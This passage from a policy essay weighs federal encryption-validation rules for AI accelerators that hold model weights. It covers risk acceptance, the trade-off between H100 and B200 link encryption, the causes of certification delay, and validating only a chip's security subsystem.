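The second choice is to document the risk. The system's security plan would identify each place where weights depend on unvalidated encryption, the firmware in use, the other protections there and the vendor's plans for certification. A senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Accepting it doesn't waive the requirement, since Congress removed agencies' power to waive these standards in 2002, and an auditor can still record the gap. A vendor's own label doesn't close the gap either. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix C*, the company uses "government ready" for software that it considers suitable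 for FedRAMP High, but that is its own judgment about the software and not a certificate for a GPU.

Finally, the developer can wait for validation or use the H100. The weights of a 1 TB model would fill 13 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, but only six B200s. The H100s would need at least two servers, so the weights or the model's intermediate results would have to cross a network. Waiting makes sense for a small model or an archive. For a company whose business depends on its newest model, waiting two or three years is effectively the same as not offering the model.

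### Whether the delay is worth it

The H100 and B200 also provide the best argument that requiring validation can make a system less secure. An agency that insisted on a certificate would choose the H100, whose multi-GPU mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, over the Blackwell-based B200, which encrypts them.

Supporters of validation can reply that nobody outside NVIDIA knows how good Blackwell's encryption is. A testing laboratory gets documents that outside researchers such as Gu and colleagues didn't have. A proper review of the entropy source should also catch faults like the broken random number generators that Brož and colleagues found in self-encrypting drives. If agencies bought unvalidated accelerators freely, chipmakers would have much less reason to submit them for validation.

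Most of the H100's delay came before NIST was involved, so abolishing the review would have saved less than a year, while starting validation earlier could have saved much more. Thales did start early with its Luna HSMs. It announced the validation on July 29, 2026, and had scheduled the software version with the new quantum-resistant algorithms for release in August. HSM buyers care about certificates above almost everything else, so Thales has good reason to plan around them. AI companies buy accelerators for speed, so NVIDIA would lose far more by delaying a new GPU to wait for a certificate than by selling it without one.

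Validating less of the chip would be more realistic. Micron and Samsung already submit only the security subsystem inside a drive's controller. An accelerator maker could do the same with the part that holds keys and encrypts traffic, keeping its design stable over several generations while changing the rest of the chip freely. Each new chip would still need some testing, but the laboratory would already know the design. If a rule like FedRAMP's covered later updates, agencies could install security fixes without waiting for a new certificate. NVIDIA's decision to submit Vera's security controller as a separate module may be a step toward this approach.
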